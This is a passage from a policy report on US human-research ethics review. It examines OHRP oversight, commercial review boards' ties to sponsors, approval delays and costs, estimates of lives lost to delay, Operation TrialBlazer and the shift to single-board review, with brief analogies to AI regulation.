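| July–September 2025 | 212 | 40 | 2 |
| October–December 2025 | 183 | 47 | 3 |

Complaints about research on people more than doubled over these quarters, while active cases fell from 11 to 3. All three remaining cases began with an allegation or other sign of trouble, so none was a routine check. The office can deal with a complaint without opening a case, and some of the fall may come from the office finishing old investigations. Still, an office with two or three open cases can't be checking many of the country's 2,300 boards.

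A single serious case can take up much of the office's time. In 2021 OHRP received a report that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. Its investigators found problems well beyond that study, including failures in how the institute's ethics board reviewed proposals. The former head of compliance estimated that the case took 60 to 70 per cent of the division's time, according to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. OHRP halted the institute's federally funded clinical research, and NIH suspended its grants for research on people. An office of ten people would struggle to handle another such case while overseeing other institutions.

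*The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP)* (2025), a joint statement by four research ethics organisations (AEREO, PRIM&R, AAHRPP and CARE-Q), warns that a weak OHRP could lead to serious lapses and harm to participants. It adds that institutions without OHRP's guidance may become more conservative about research. This is plausible because, according to Babb's history, unclear federal demands had the same effect after the earlier scandals. Cutting OHRP could therefore leave cautious universities with as much paperwork as before and give careless boards even less reason to worry about enforcement.

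The president's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would keep the office and place it under an assistant secretary for civil rights and appeals, according to *New Animal Research Oversight Office Proposed in President's FY2027 Budget* (Cobb, 2026).

### Whether boards favour their clients

Investigators have found close financial ties and some poor conduct, but nobody has yet shown that boards go easier on the clients they depend on.

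The best-documented tie is between WCG and Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic. WCG reviewed 17 of the company's trials between 2012 and late 2019, when Novo Holdings invested in WCG, or about two a year. In the six years since, it has reviewed at least 46, or nearly eight a year. The New York Times got these figures through a freedom of information request, because the public version of the federal database leaves out the boards' names as commercial secrets.

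Some of that increase probably came about because Novo was testing the drug in Ozempic against many more conditions and independent boards were gaining work from other companies too. Without knowing how many trials Novo sent elsewhere, we can't tell whether it came to favour WCG. The figures also don't show how strictly WCG reviewed the trials. WCG has said it keeps its commercial interests separate from its reviews, but in 2021 it warned investors that regulators might say its other services compromised the integrity of its ethics decisions.

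Advarra is in a similar position. It has reviewed trials of at least ten drugs in which a Blackstone company had invested, and says Blackstone has never tried to influence a review. Three former employees described quotas for processing consent forms, and one said people who fell short received warnings. Advarra denies having quotas. If the employees are right, the firm was pressing staff to work quickly, which could make reviews careless for every client without favouring any of them.

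Older evidence concerns Copernicus, one of the two boards that formed WCG. It received 83 notices of protocol violations in trials of the antibiotic Ketek and did not tell the FDA. Its chief executive told a congressional hearing in 2008 that the number had not seemed alarming at the time. The board may have been protecting a client, but it may also have filed the notices without thinking about them.

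Advarra also approved a trial in which genetic tests had shown that 274 volunteers were especially prone to brain injury from the drug. Under the protocol, nobody was to tell them. Two of the 274 died, and over 100 more had swelling or bleeding in the brain. Advarra may have approved the trial because it depended on the sponsor. But Advarra says that ethics panels outside the United States approved the protocol too, so the boards may instead have misjudged it.

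Sponsors could also shop around for a lenient board. The disagreements between boards in the same-protocol studies suggest that this would often work. If each board had a one-in-four chance of refusing a trial, as in the British WHEAT exercise, and decided independently, two boards would both refuse it only one time in 16. Real boards share many views, so the benefit of trying a second board would be smaller. Nobody seems to have tracked how many refused protocols reappear at another board.

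Sponsors may not need to look for a lenient board, because a board that knows a client can leave may be lenient without being asked. Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study, and to do it quickly, to satisfy a client. AI developers would have the same leverage over evaluators they chose and paid. Market concentration makes the effect harder to predict. Sponsors have few alternatives to WCG and Advarra, and losing one client hurts a large firm less, but a client unhappy with one of the two can still go to the other.

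Independent boards also have a commercial reason to be careful, because a scandal can ruin them, as it did Coast. But the risk of scandal restrains them only if outsiders learn about their bad decisions, and GAO had to make up a medical device to expose one.

A direct comparison of university and independent boards would help most. Senators asked for one in 2020, according to Ropes & Gray's *The US Government Accountability Office Recommends Actions to Improve Federal Oversight* (2023). GAO's report compared the boards' markets, policies and inspection results but did not test which kind made better decisions. A fair test would send the same flawed protocols to both kinds without warning and count how many flaws each found. To detect whether boards favor valued clients, it would also have to make some protocols appear to come from those clients and others from sponsors the board didn't know.

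## What review costs in time, money and lives

Independent boards mainly sell speed, so it helps to know how long other boards take. Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues (2019), in *Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics*, surveyed American boards for the RAND Corporation shortly before the revised Common Rule took effect. GAO summarises the survey's review times for 263 boards in 2017 and 2018. More recent figures come from Mount Sinai's *Q3 July to September 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025) and Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction*.

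| Boards | Period | Days for full-board review | Days for expedited review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government boards, average | 2017–18 | About 25 | |
| University boards, average | 2017–18 | About 44 | |
| Mount Sinai, median | July–September 2025 | 60 | 36 |
| Boston University, median | 2026 | 22 | 5 |

The RAND survey gave no average for independent boards, but two that GAO questioned took about three weeks to reach final approval. Two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks, almost three times the RAND average for university boards, so they were probably unusually slow.

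Waits vary at least as much in Europe. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracks the approval of an observational study of brain injuries. The median centre waited 114 days for permission, and waits ranged from one day, in Serbia and Romania, to 535 days, at a centre in Britain. For *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, researchers sent one of two studies to each of 34 boards. No board objected, but the time to a final vote ranged from 0 to 130 days, with a median of 38.5.

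According to PRIM&R's *RAND Corporation Report on IRB Demographics and Function*, a majority of both researchers and board representatives in the RAND survey thought their board ran with reasonable efficiency, and fewer than half of the researchers reported problems getting reviews. Researchers may be holding back criticism, though. IFP, a think tank that wants to let academics choose their own board, found that most of the academics it interviewed would criticise their university's board only anonymously, for fear of retaliation.

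### Whose delay it is

The time from submission to approval includes time when the board is waiting for the researcher. Hunter cites figures from New South Wales in 2012 showing that applications spent an average of 77 days in review, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers. Some of the wait comes before submission. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a study at 14 sites, where the local researchers took an average of 45 days to submit their applications and the boards took 14 days to approve them.

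Researchers also cause delay by submitting poor applications. Elaine Larson and colleagues at Columbia University examined the minutes for 33 protocols that had needed at least two full-board reviews. Larson said in Relias Media's *Quality Improvement Project Reveals Reasons for Long IRB Approval Process* that most delays arose because researchers had not described their research adequately. The boards wrote the minutes, so this explanation also reflects their opinion.

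Other committees account for much of the rest. A hospital may want a radiation safety committee to check the scans in a trial, a biosafety committee to check any hazardous organisms, and an office to work out which tests Medicare will pay for. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) analysed 807 trials at five University of California campuses, all working under the same university policies. At three campuses, 15 per cent of trials needed three or more of these extra reviews, and the median approval took 58 days. At the other two, half the trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days.

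The extra reviews can continue after the ethics board has finished. At the San Diego campus, they added a median of 36 days between the board's approval and the release of the consent form, according to *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board*. Berry and colleagues found that many institutions use the board's review as a convenient point to make sure that the other reviews have happened, so ethics boards probably get some of the blame for the delay.

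Adding a committee to help the board doesn't necessarily save time. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* describes an attempt to have separate committees check the science of each protocol. The median ethics board review took 24 days before the change and 30 days after.

The sponsor and the hospital also negotiate a contract that settles who pays for what. An earlier study of 218 cancer trials, which Caligiuri and colleagues cite, found that board approval took up less than a quarter of the total time needed to start a trial. How much a faster board would help depends on whether the hospital negotiates during the review or after it. If the hospital spends four months negotiating while the board spends two months on the protocol, a faster board wouldn't start the trial any sooner. If the hospital waits for the board's approval before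 negotiating, each day cut from the review starts the trial a day sooner.

Boards can still cause delays themselves. In the California study, three committees handled 30 per cent of the trials but accounted for 82 per cent of the exceptionally long committee reviews. Heavy workloads lengthened approval times, and trained staff shortened them. The campuses' median approval time also fell from 103 days to 62 over three quarters in which their directors received monthly feedback. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the study included only trials that were both submitted and approved in 2014. A trial submitted in late September could therefore count only if its approval took about three months or less.

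### What it costs in money

Silberman and Kahn (2011), writing in the *Milbank Quarterly*, searched for every study with original data on how much time or money ethics review takes, or how it limits what researchers can study. They found 52. They counted any of these effects as a burden only if it added nothing to participants' protection. They concluded that review imposes some burden, but that the evidence was too limited to give a valid estimate of its size or to serve as a basis for reform. However, they thought repeated local review was likely to be burdensome for research at several sites.

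Advocates of reform sometimes draw stronger conclusions than this evidence supports. IFP cites the same 52 studies and concludes that boards impose "substantial and uneven burdens without clear corresponding gains in participant protection". The studies support the claim that the burdens are uneven, but Silberman and Kahn said nobody could yet tell how substantial they were.

Researchers never see a bill for review because universities pay for their boards out of overheads, the share of a grant that covers buildings and administration. AAHRPP's survey allows a rough estimate. The median organisation spent $670,000 a year on its boards and had about 890 active studies that a board had reviewed, or about $750 per study per year. (Dividing one median by another gives only the order of magnitude.) Independent boards do publish prices. One quoted IFP $1,105 and about seven days to confirm that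 a study was exempt. IFP also compared the fees that 44 universities and three independent boards charge companies. The fees were similar, though the independent boards charged more for continuing review.

These sums are small next to a typical large NIH grant, which IFP puts at $664,000 a year. The researchers' own time can cost far more. Green's team spent 4,680 staff hours on approvals for one study, which would come to $234,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. That study had 43 sites and an unusually difficult approval process, so it is closer to a worst case than an average. Whitney and Schneider, two of the critics discussed earlier, cite scattered data suggesting that compliance can take up to 15 per cent of a research budget.

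The work also continues after approval. According to *NIH IRB Metrics* (Gommel and Grant, 2026), the NIH's own board had 1,963 active studies in May 2026 and had received 2,439 forms since January. NIH researchers now have seven days to send the board every safety report they receive from the sponsor of an experimental drug. Previously they could send only those they judged relevant at the NIH site. The change might help the board notice a danger sooner, or it might make the important reports harder to find.

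### Counting the lives lost to delay

If a new treatment saves lives, delaying the proof that it works means more people die. Christie and colleagues in Australia made an early attempt to estimate how many. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1 per cent a year, or 360 people. Ethics review of one cancer trial had taken two months, a sixth of a year, so they estimated that 60 patients died because of the wait. This wrongly assumes that holding up one trial would halt all of a country's progress against cancer, much of which comes from research abroad or has other causes.

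In 2011 Whitney and Schneider published a better method, which traces how delaying a single trial affects patients. Their example was ISIS-2, an international trial that tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in people who had just had heart attacks. Together, the two drugs cut deaths from vascular causes over five weeks by 42 per cent.

The trial recruited about 17,200 patients between 1985 and 1987, including 6,000 in Britain but only 400 in the United States. British doctors could get consent by mentioning that the patient would be taking part in research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, blamed the American consent rules for slow recruitment there and thought the rules had caused "at least a few thousand unnecessary deaths" worldwide.

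Whitney and Schneider's calculation for the United States goes like this:

1. American hospitals admitted about 760,000 heart attack patients in 1987. About 31 per cent would have been suitable for the treatment, which gives 235,600 a year, or 19,633 a month.
2. The treatment prevented 5.6 deaths for every 100 patients. If every suitable patient received it, it would therefore save about 1,099 lives a month.
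3. American hospitals recruited 12 patients a month and British ones 177. If the Americans had matched the British, the trial would have finished eight months sooner. Eight months at 1,099 lives a month is about 8,800 lives.
4. Not every suitable patient gets a new treatment. Use in the United States rose from about 1 per cent before the trial to 76 per cent by 1998, an increase of 75 percentage points. Three quarters of 8,800 is about 6,600.

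The published answer, which Hunter reproduces, is 6,538. The small difference probably comes from rounding.

Whitney and Schneider discuss a range of values for three of these inputs. The next table shows the recalculated deaths for each, to the nearest hundred, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Input | Low value | Deaths | High value | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months of delay | 6 | 4,900 | 20 | 16,500 |
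| Deaths prevented per 100 patients | 4.5 | 5,300 | 6.6 | 7,800 |
| Increase in use, in percentage points | 68 | 6,000 | 79 | 6,900 |
| All three together | | 3,600 | | 20,500 |

The delay matters most. Collins thought six months was a conservative estimate of its length. The 20-month figure assumes that American hospitals could have matched British recruitment per capita, which would have meant 748 patients a month instead of 12.

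### Where the estimate is weak

The formula has no term for the share of the delay that ethics review caused, so it attributes the whole delay to review. Whitney and Schneider admit that they can't prove how much the consent rules slowed the trial. American hospitals might also have recruited slowly because their doctors doubted the treatment or preferred other trials. If review caused half the delay, the estimate falls to about 3,300 deaths, and if it caused a fifth, to about 1,300. Hunter's objection that researchers should seek consent anyway would reduce the estimate further, but this depends on how much consent is needed. Someone could believe in informed consent and still think that a person having a heart attack shouldn't have to read 1,750 words to give it.

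The time a committee spends on an application is easier to attribute. Hunter calculates that if ISIS-2 had been delayed by only New South Wales's average of 77 days in review, the delay would have led to 2,087 deaths. Counting only the 45 days with the committee lowers the figure to about 1,200. If contract negotiations would have held up the trial for just as long anyway, no deaths would be attributable to the review.

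The treatment's slow adoption spreads the deaths caused by the delay over a longer period but doesn't change the total. The calculation seems to assume that doctors would have started using the treatment on three quarters of suitable patients as soon as the results appeared, but this took about ten years. If use rose steadily over those ten years and the delay moved the whole rise back by eight months, then at most points in the decade use would be five percentage points lower than without the delay, and about 55 more people would die each month. Over 120 months, that comes to about 6,600 deaths, the same as in the original calculation.

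This reasoning holds only if the publication of ISIS-2 started the rise. An Italian trial, GISSI, had already reported in 1986 that streptokinase saved lives after heart attacks. If American doctors would gradually have adopted the treatment on that evidence, an earlier ISIS-2 result would have made less difference.

A bigger problem is that ISIS-2 is an unusual example. Whitney and Schneider acknowledge that very few trials find that a cheap treatment for a common condition prevents so many deaths. Many trials find that a treatment doesn't work, and Hunter points out that no lives are lost by delaying those. But if one trial in 100 were as valuable as ISIS-2 and the other 99 saved nobody, delaying all of them by eight months would still lose an average of 66 lives per trial, or about eight for each month of delay. The one in 100 is made up, and the true share could be much lower. Hunter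 also points out that researchers work on other projects while they wait, but patients still get each useful result late.

Whitney and Schneider meant only to show how to estimate the lives lost to review, and they said that a full analysis would also count the lives it saves. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Whitney went further in a later book, accepting that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade while causing tens of thousands. One trial from the 1980s isn't enough to support that total, which would require a list of successful trials and how long review delayed each one.

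First Things' *Human Subjects Research Ethics Protections Should Not Be Dilluted* (2011) objected to Whitney and Schneider's argument on the grounds that protecting the people in a study has taken priority over getting results quickly since the Nuremberg Code. That is a good reason not to trade a participant's safety for a faster answer, but it doesn't justify delays that protect nobody, such as a month spent waiting for the next board meeting.

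### The Michigan checklist

Federal overseers can also interrupt a study that is under way. The best-known case began when Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins University, worked with Michigan's hospital association to prevent infections from catheters in large veins. Intensive care staff followed a short checklist: washing their hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin if possible, and removing any catheter the patient no longer needed.

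Pronovost and colleagues published the results from 103 units in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006. Before the project, the median unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. Within three months the median was zero. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed to the fall.

The Johns Hopkins ethics board had treated the project as exempt from review. After a complaint, OHRP concluded in 2007 that the project was research on people, so the board should have reviewed it and the researchers should have obtained consent or a formal waiver. The researchers stopped collecting data. In a *New York Times* article that December, the surgeon Atul Gawande protested that the ruling had also halted plans to extend the programme to New Jersey and Rhode Island.

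In February 2008 OHRP announced that the Michigan hospitals could keep using the checklist without a board's approval, because they were now using it only to care for patients and no longer for research. OHRP didn't withdraw its view that the original project had needed review, but said the project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. The dispute was therefore about a step that one board member could have completed alone.

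Nobody has shown how many infections, if any, the interruption caused. Hospitals could always use the checklist without permission, and needed it only to study whether the checklist worked. The rule therefore discouraged measurement that posed almost no risk to patients. An AI law could have the same flaw if it required approval for formal safety tests of a system but not for its everyday use.

The case also complicates the usual complaint that boards are slow. This board let the study through quickly, and the federal government found against the university as a result. Other boards could reasonably conclude that it was safer to send the next such project to full review.

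### Research that changes or never happens

These figures leave out studies that never started, since those have no approval time. Whitney and Schneider say that regulation has prevented whole categories of emergency research in the United States. Someone in cardiac arrest can't read a consent form, and there may be no time to find a relative. Whitney and Schneider also suspect that some researchers don't attempt certain studies because they expect trouble, but they don't say how many.

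Other studies go ahead, but only after long delays. IFP describes a rare-disease project that used only samples already in storage, work that normally qualifies for exemption or expedited review. The university made the researchers apply through a staff "IRB writer," who took six months to produce a first draft. Contradictory edits followed, and approval took two and a half years. IFP chose the case because it was extreme, but a researcher who hears about a similar case may well pick a different subject.

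Consent rules can also bias a study's results. If researchers can include only patients who agree, they miss those who die early, are too ill to answer or have no family nearby. In 2004, Jack Tu and colleagues studied a Canadian stroke registry that needed consent to record patients' details. Only 39 per cent of eligible patients enrolled in the first phase and 51 per cent in the second. Relying on the registry would have made strokes seem far less deadly than they are. Among the patients who enrolled, 6.9 per cent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 per cent of those who did not.

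The registry only collected information, so the main risk to patients was a loss of privacy. A board that insisted on consent would have protected that privacy, but future stroke patients might get worse care because of the misleading data. Those future patients would never appear in the board's files. The balance would be quite different for a trial of a risky drug, since a patient who hasn't agreed could suffer direct physical harm.

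Review can stop or change a study without any loss to the public. For example, a board may make researchers drop a dangerous procedure, and Silberman and Kahn's definition of burden rightly excludes such changes. But applying that definition requires deciding which changes protected people, and the studies of disagreement between boards suggest that this would be difficult.

### Operation TrialBlazer

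On 22 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced a plan to speed up clinical trials. In the announcement its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., complained of "a system that drives too much clinical research overseas". The plan, *Operation TrialBlazer* (HHS, 2026), makes its case mainly on foreign competition. China's share of Phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people, overtook that of the United States in 2021. In 2024 China registered more than 7,100 trials of all kinds, 39 per cent of the world's total.

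The plan blames ethics boards for part of the gap. An American company may start a trial 30 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objects. HHS calls this wait comparable to those in China and Australia. But board approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can then add as much as 13 months before the first patient enrols. Some boards don't look at a protocol until the FDA's 30 days are over, even though the two reviews could overlap. Among other changes, the plan would extend single-board review to more trials.

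The same document suggests that ethics review is a fairly small part of the problem. Companies that ask the FDA for a preliminary meeting submit their formal application an average of 380 days later, before most of the delay blamed on boards begins. HHS names budget and contract negotiations as key barriers to opening a trial at each site once the FDA has allowed it. The 13-month figure is also a maximum for several steps combined, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical board takes.

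China's advantage also has several causes. Phase 1 trials take an average of seven months there, compared with 17 or more in the United States, and cost 32 to 52 per cent less, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation TrialBlazer to strengthen clinical trials*. Faster ethics review wouldn't remove the difference in cost. HHS also credits government investment, and acknowledges that China's flexible route for some advanced therapies involves trade-offs in oversight and quality.

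Australia is the better model for reformers. A trial there can begin within 70 days of the final protocol, according to HHS. The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI 2026) recommends the Australian scheme as an example that the United States could improve on. Under that scheme, the company notifies the national medicines regulator, which doesn't usually evaluate the trial, and an ethics committee does the main review. Australia therefore saves time by removing the regulator's review and relying more heavily on the ethics committee.

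Most of the American plan isn't binding yet. Ropes & Gray (2026) describes it as largely proposals, draft guidance, voluntary pilots and requests for information. Letting reviews overlap and removing duplicate ones are the changes most likely to save time without weakening protection, because reviewers would still have as long to consider the risks. Saving time matters less to people who want AI approval partly because it would slow development.

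## What happened when review was centralised

The United States began replacing duplicate ethics reviews with single-board review eight years before Operation TrialBlazer. Under single-board review, all the hospitals in a study agree to accept one board's decision. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on centralising an approval system, because the number of boards per study fell while the criteria for approval stayed the same.

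The experiment is rough because the rules applied to whole classes of research at once, so no similar group of studies kept the old system for comparison. The larger of the two changes also came weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted research everywhere. Different studies still go to different boards because the United States didn't create a national one, so the reform removes disagreement within a trial but not between trials.

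### The rules from 2018 to 2026

The NIH's policy took effect on 25 January 2018 and covers NIH-funded studies in which several American sites follow the same protocol. From 20 January 2020, the revised Common Rule applied a similar requirement to most federally supported research involving more than one institution. Exceptions apply where a law, including tribal law, requires more than one review, or where the funding agency decides a single board would be inappropriate. The agency either names the board or accepts one that the lead institution proposes.

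These rules don't cover most of the trials the FDA regulates, because companies pay for them. The FDA has allowed hospitals to share a review since 1981, but many were reluctant to do so. In September 2022 it proposed to make single-board review compulsory. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) puts the net savings at between $87 million and $882 million a year. The tenfold range suggests that little was known about what the old system cost.

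The proposal has no rule for who would choose the board. A company running its own trial would probably make the choice itself, and one lenient board could then approve the trial at every site. Much of the work would presumably go to the two firms that already dominate independent review.

By early December 2026 the FDA had not issued a final rule. The TrialBlazer plan still includes the proposal, but Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) lists it as a "potential rulemaking", and BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that the formal process can take more than a year. The health department is planning a separate proposal on exemptions and the oversight of boards, according to the *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) by APLU, an association of public universities.

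### Faster boards, slower sites

Single boards look best when researchers count only the time a board takes to decide. The FDA reports that when a major protocol change forced a trial to close temporarily, hospitals using the National Cancer Institute's central board for cancer trials reopened it in less than 48 hours on average. Hospitals using their own boards took 40.5 days. Abbott and colleagues found that shared boards decided on company-sponsored trials in a fifth of the time local boards took. Neither result shows how long hospitals took to do everything else required before enrolling patients.

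*Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* (Hunter, Willson and colleagues, 2024) describes one company's attempt to test a monitoring device at four children's hospitals. The shared board took 42 weeks to approve the first hospital and an average of 4 weeks for each of the others. The average across all four was 13.5 weeks, almost the same as the 14 weeks that the hospitals' own boards took. If the shared board had handled 20 hospitals at the same rate, the average would have fallen to about 6 weeks. Centralised review therefore has a long initial delay, and it saves time only when many sites share the same board.

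These hospitals didn't get even that benefit, because local processing came on top of the shared board's own processing. Together the two added an average of 6.5 months per hospital. Contract negotiations took longer, about 41 weeks.

A larger set of studies comes from the Trial Innovation Network, a federally funded group whose three single boards had handled more than 70 studies by 2022. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) gives separate times for each stage. The boards took a median of between 56 and 77.5 days, depending on the year, to review the main protocol and the lead site. Once another hospital applied to join, approval took only 12 to 14 days on average. But in 2018 the median hospital took 147 days to apply after being invited. By 2021 this had fallen to 95 days, as hospitals got used to the process, but it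 was still about seven times as long as the board took to approve the application.

The wait also depends heavily on the hospital. Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study*, examined 85 sites in a study that used a single board although no federal rule required it. In 40 per cent of cases the site carried out a local review anyway. Sites in the Midwest finished their local step an average of 129 days sooner than sites in the South. The single board's approval came 103 days later for sites affiliated with a major research university than for others.

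The slowest sites were those using SMART IRB, a standard agreement that NIH funded to speed things up. That doesn't prove the agreement causes delay, because large universities may be both more likely to use it and slower for other reasons, such as having more offices that must sign.

### Where the work went

Suppose a researcher in Utah wants to run a trial at ten hospitals. Under the old system, each hospital's research team applied to its own board. Under the Trial Innovation Network's version of single-board review, the process goes like this:

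1. The lead team finds a board willing to cover all ten hospitals and budgets for its fees, which often include a charge for each site.
2. Each hospital signs a reliance agreement, a contract in which it accepts the board's decision and the two sides divide up the remaining duties.
3. Each hospital tells the board about its state's laws, its usual treatments, its required consent wording and its researchers' conflicts of interest.
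4. The board reviews the main protocol.
5. Each hospital carries out its own checks, such as radiation safety and staff training.
6. The board approves the hospitals one by one, and each hospital then gives its own permission to start.

Only the fourth and sixth steps involve an ethics board's judgement. The rest is coordination, and much of it falls on the lead researcher's team, which now has to pass messages between the board and nine hospitals it doesn't control. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a March 2022 workshop of 63 people from 47 institutions and agencies. Nearly all the participants said that research teams struggled with these new duties. Many lead researchers didn't know about the requirement, or assumed that their own university's board would take on the review.

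The other main complaint at the workshop was that hospitals kept reviewing studies they had handed over to an outside board. Some made a brief administrative check, but others reassessed the studies against all the legal criteria for approval. One reason is that a hospital relying on an outside board is still responsible for protecting the people in research on its premises, and it needs to know what that research is. Another is that its other safety committees may run their reviews through the ethics board's software, so it asks for a full application even when its own board has nothing to decide.

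The old duplication partly survived because the reform centralised the decision but left much of the responsibility with hospitals, which kept doing their own checks since they could still be blamed. Hospitals would probably also do their own checks on AI if a national regulator approved a diagnostic system but each hospital remained answerable for any harm the system did there.

The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a public-private partnership that tries to make trials more efficient, interviewed 34 people about the NIH policy soon after it began. They worked at two universities and in senior research administration elsewhere. Some said the policy had made review simpler, but more said it had not and had created new inefficiencies, which they blamed on unclear roles, poor communication systems and heavier workloads. These were early impressions, and the falling times at the Trial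 Innovation Network suggest that some of the trouble was temporary, though some remained four years later, when the workshop met.

Small, low-risk studies seem to gain least. According to the workshop report, most institutions complete an expedited review in under two weeks, so arranging for another board to do it can take more effort than doing it twice. Johnson and colleagues suggest requiring a single board only for studies with, say, five or more sites. The device trial's figures are consistent with this. But these accounts come mostly from people who run boards or research offices, which had to absorb the new work. Patients and ordinary researchers, who might value the change more, hardly feature.

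Research teams have hired coordinators and boards have bought software for centralised review, but Johnson and colleagues say these expenses are poorly documented and that nobody has compared them with the cost of local review.

### What a distant board doesn't know

Defenders of local review say that a board in another state can't know the hospital, its patients or its researchers. Some of that missing knowledge is needed to judge risk. Several trials in the network compared a new treatment with the usual one, but the usual one differed between hospitals. The same experiment could therefore depart slightly from normal care at one hospital and substantially at another. The protocols generally didn't mention these differences, and the boards often learned of them by chance while talking to hospital staff. The boards now ask about them in advance.

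Morain, Bollinger and colleagues (2024), in *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, surveyed 21 experts over several rounds. Sixteen of the 20 who completed the second round thought existing procedures took proper account of state and local law, but only nine thought the same about the characteristics of the local population. When asked for the most important goal of gathering local information, ten chose compliance with laws and policies and nine chose protecting participants. The panel was small and deliberately selected, but its answers suggest that boards are better at collecting facts about rules than about patients, and that procedural drift can persist after centralisation.

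Misconduct is also harder to handle. A single outside board can suspend a study at a hospital, but only the hospital can discipline the researcher, and it may have to act on the board's findings without seeing all the evidence.

### Britain and Australia

Britain avoids most of this coordination because its committees belong to one national service. One opinion covers the whole country, and no hospital has to sign a contract with the committee that issues it. Britain's median time of about four weeks is roughly half the Trial Innovation Network's best figure for a main protocol. The network handled only multi-site studies, which may be harder to review, so this comparison probably overstates Britain's advantage somewhat.

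A fast ethics opinion doesn't guarantee a fast start, since the longest wait in the European brain injury study was at a British centre. Britain's advantage comes from its deadline, common rules and central management as well as its single opinion. The United States adopted the single opinion without the national service that makes it easy to obtain in Britain.

Australia's notification scheme removes a different kind of duplication by usually leaving out the drug regulator's evaluation, which Britain and the United States keep alongside ethics review. HHS says that approval in Australia takes as little as 21 to 28 days and that hospitals are ready to start within 6 to 12 weeks.

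That speed depends on the committee being able to judge a drug's dangers itself or find someone who can. Australian committees disagreed sharply over the mock request to reuse trial data, but that request raised questions of consent and privacy, so the disagreement is weak evidence of how well they judge toxicity.

### One board or three

Whether several boards protect people better than one depends on how their decisions combine. The reviewer in the earlier worked example misses 40 per cent of harmful proposals and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose three boards with the same error rates review each proposal independently.

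If all three boards must approve, a harmful proposal gets through only when all of them miss the danger, and the chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. But a harmless proposal must also pass all three, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, so 27.1 per cent are wrongly refused. If one approval is enough, a harmful proposal is stopped only when all three boards catch it. That happens 21.6 per cent of the time, so 78.4 per cent get through.

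These figures hold only if one board's mistakes are unrelated to another's. But all three boards read the same protocol, and if the applicant has left out a danger, all three may miss it. The last column of the table shows the results if half of each board's misses are of this kind, meaning that 20 per cent of harmful proposals contain a danger no board can see, and each board independently misses a quarter of the rest.

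| Rule | Harmless proposals refused | Harmful proposals approved, independent mistakes | Harmful proposals approved, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One board decides | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| All three must approve | 27.1% | 6.4% | 21.3% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| One approval is enough | 0.1% | 78.4% | 66.3% |

If boards share blind spots, requiring three approvals cuts the misses by about half instead of by five sixths. If every miss were shared, the extra boards would catch nothing more. The real overlap is unknown. The table's assumption implies a kappa of about 0.38 between two boards on harmful proposals, not far from the 0.29 in Angell's British test, but that test was small and used ordinary applications.

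A second reviewer is more useful if it looks for different things than the first does, so Australia probably loses more by dropping the regulator's evaluation of a drug than the United States does by dropping a second ethics board.

Extra boards must also prevent enough harm to justify the added refusals and reviews. In the earlier example, with 20 harmful proposals in 1,000, requiring three approvals instead of one would stop about seven more harmful proposals, but it would also refuse about 168 more harmless ones and take 2,000 more reviews. If a wrongful refusal again counts as 20 units of damage and a review as 1, the two extra boards are worthwhile only if each harmful proposal would do more than about 800 units of damage, compared with 247 for the first board. That threshold rises to about 1,430 if the boards share half of their misses. Requiring several independent approvals therefore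 makes sense for a few proposals that could be disastrous, which might include releasing a frontier model, but not for routine ones.

In the old American system, each board decided only for its own hospital, so none of the rules in the table applied. With three hospitals of equal size, a harmful trial would have started at one or more of them 78.4 per cent of the time, but at all three only 6.4 per cent of the time. On average it would have started at 1.2 hospitals. Under a single board it starts at all three 40 per cent of the time and otherwise at none, which also averages 1.2. Unless the single board is better than the boards it replaces, centralising leaves the average number of patients exposed unchanged, but the trial now starts at either every hospital or none.

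This leaves out one advantage of the old system. The FDA complains that when one hospital's board demanded a change to the protocol, the researchers might have to resubmit it to all the other boards. That could cause long delays, but it also meant that a danger noticed at one hospital could lead to a safer trial at every hospital.

### Disagreement that nobody sees

The research ethicist Sarah Edwards has warned that a single opinion may hide disagreement between committees without resolving it. The sleep box exercise supports her warning, since a quarter of the committees refused the study. Normally the researchers would have heard from only one committee, and would not have known that the result depended partly on which committee reviewed their study.

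But the old system didn't resolve disagreements either. When American boards each asked for their own changes to one trial, nobody brought them together to decide which changes were right. A single opinion at least applies equally to everyone in a trial, even when it is wrong.

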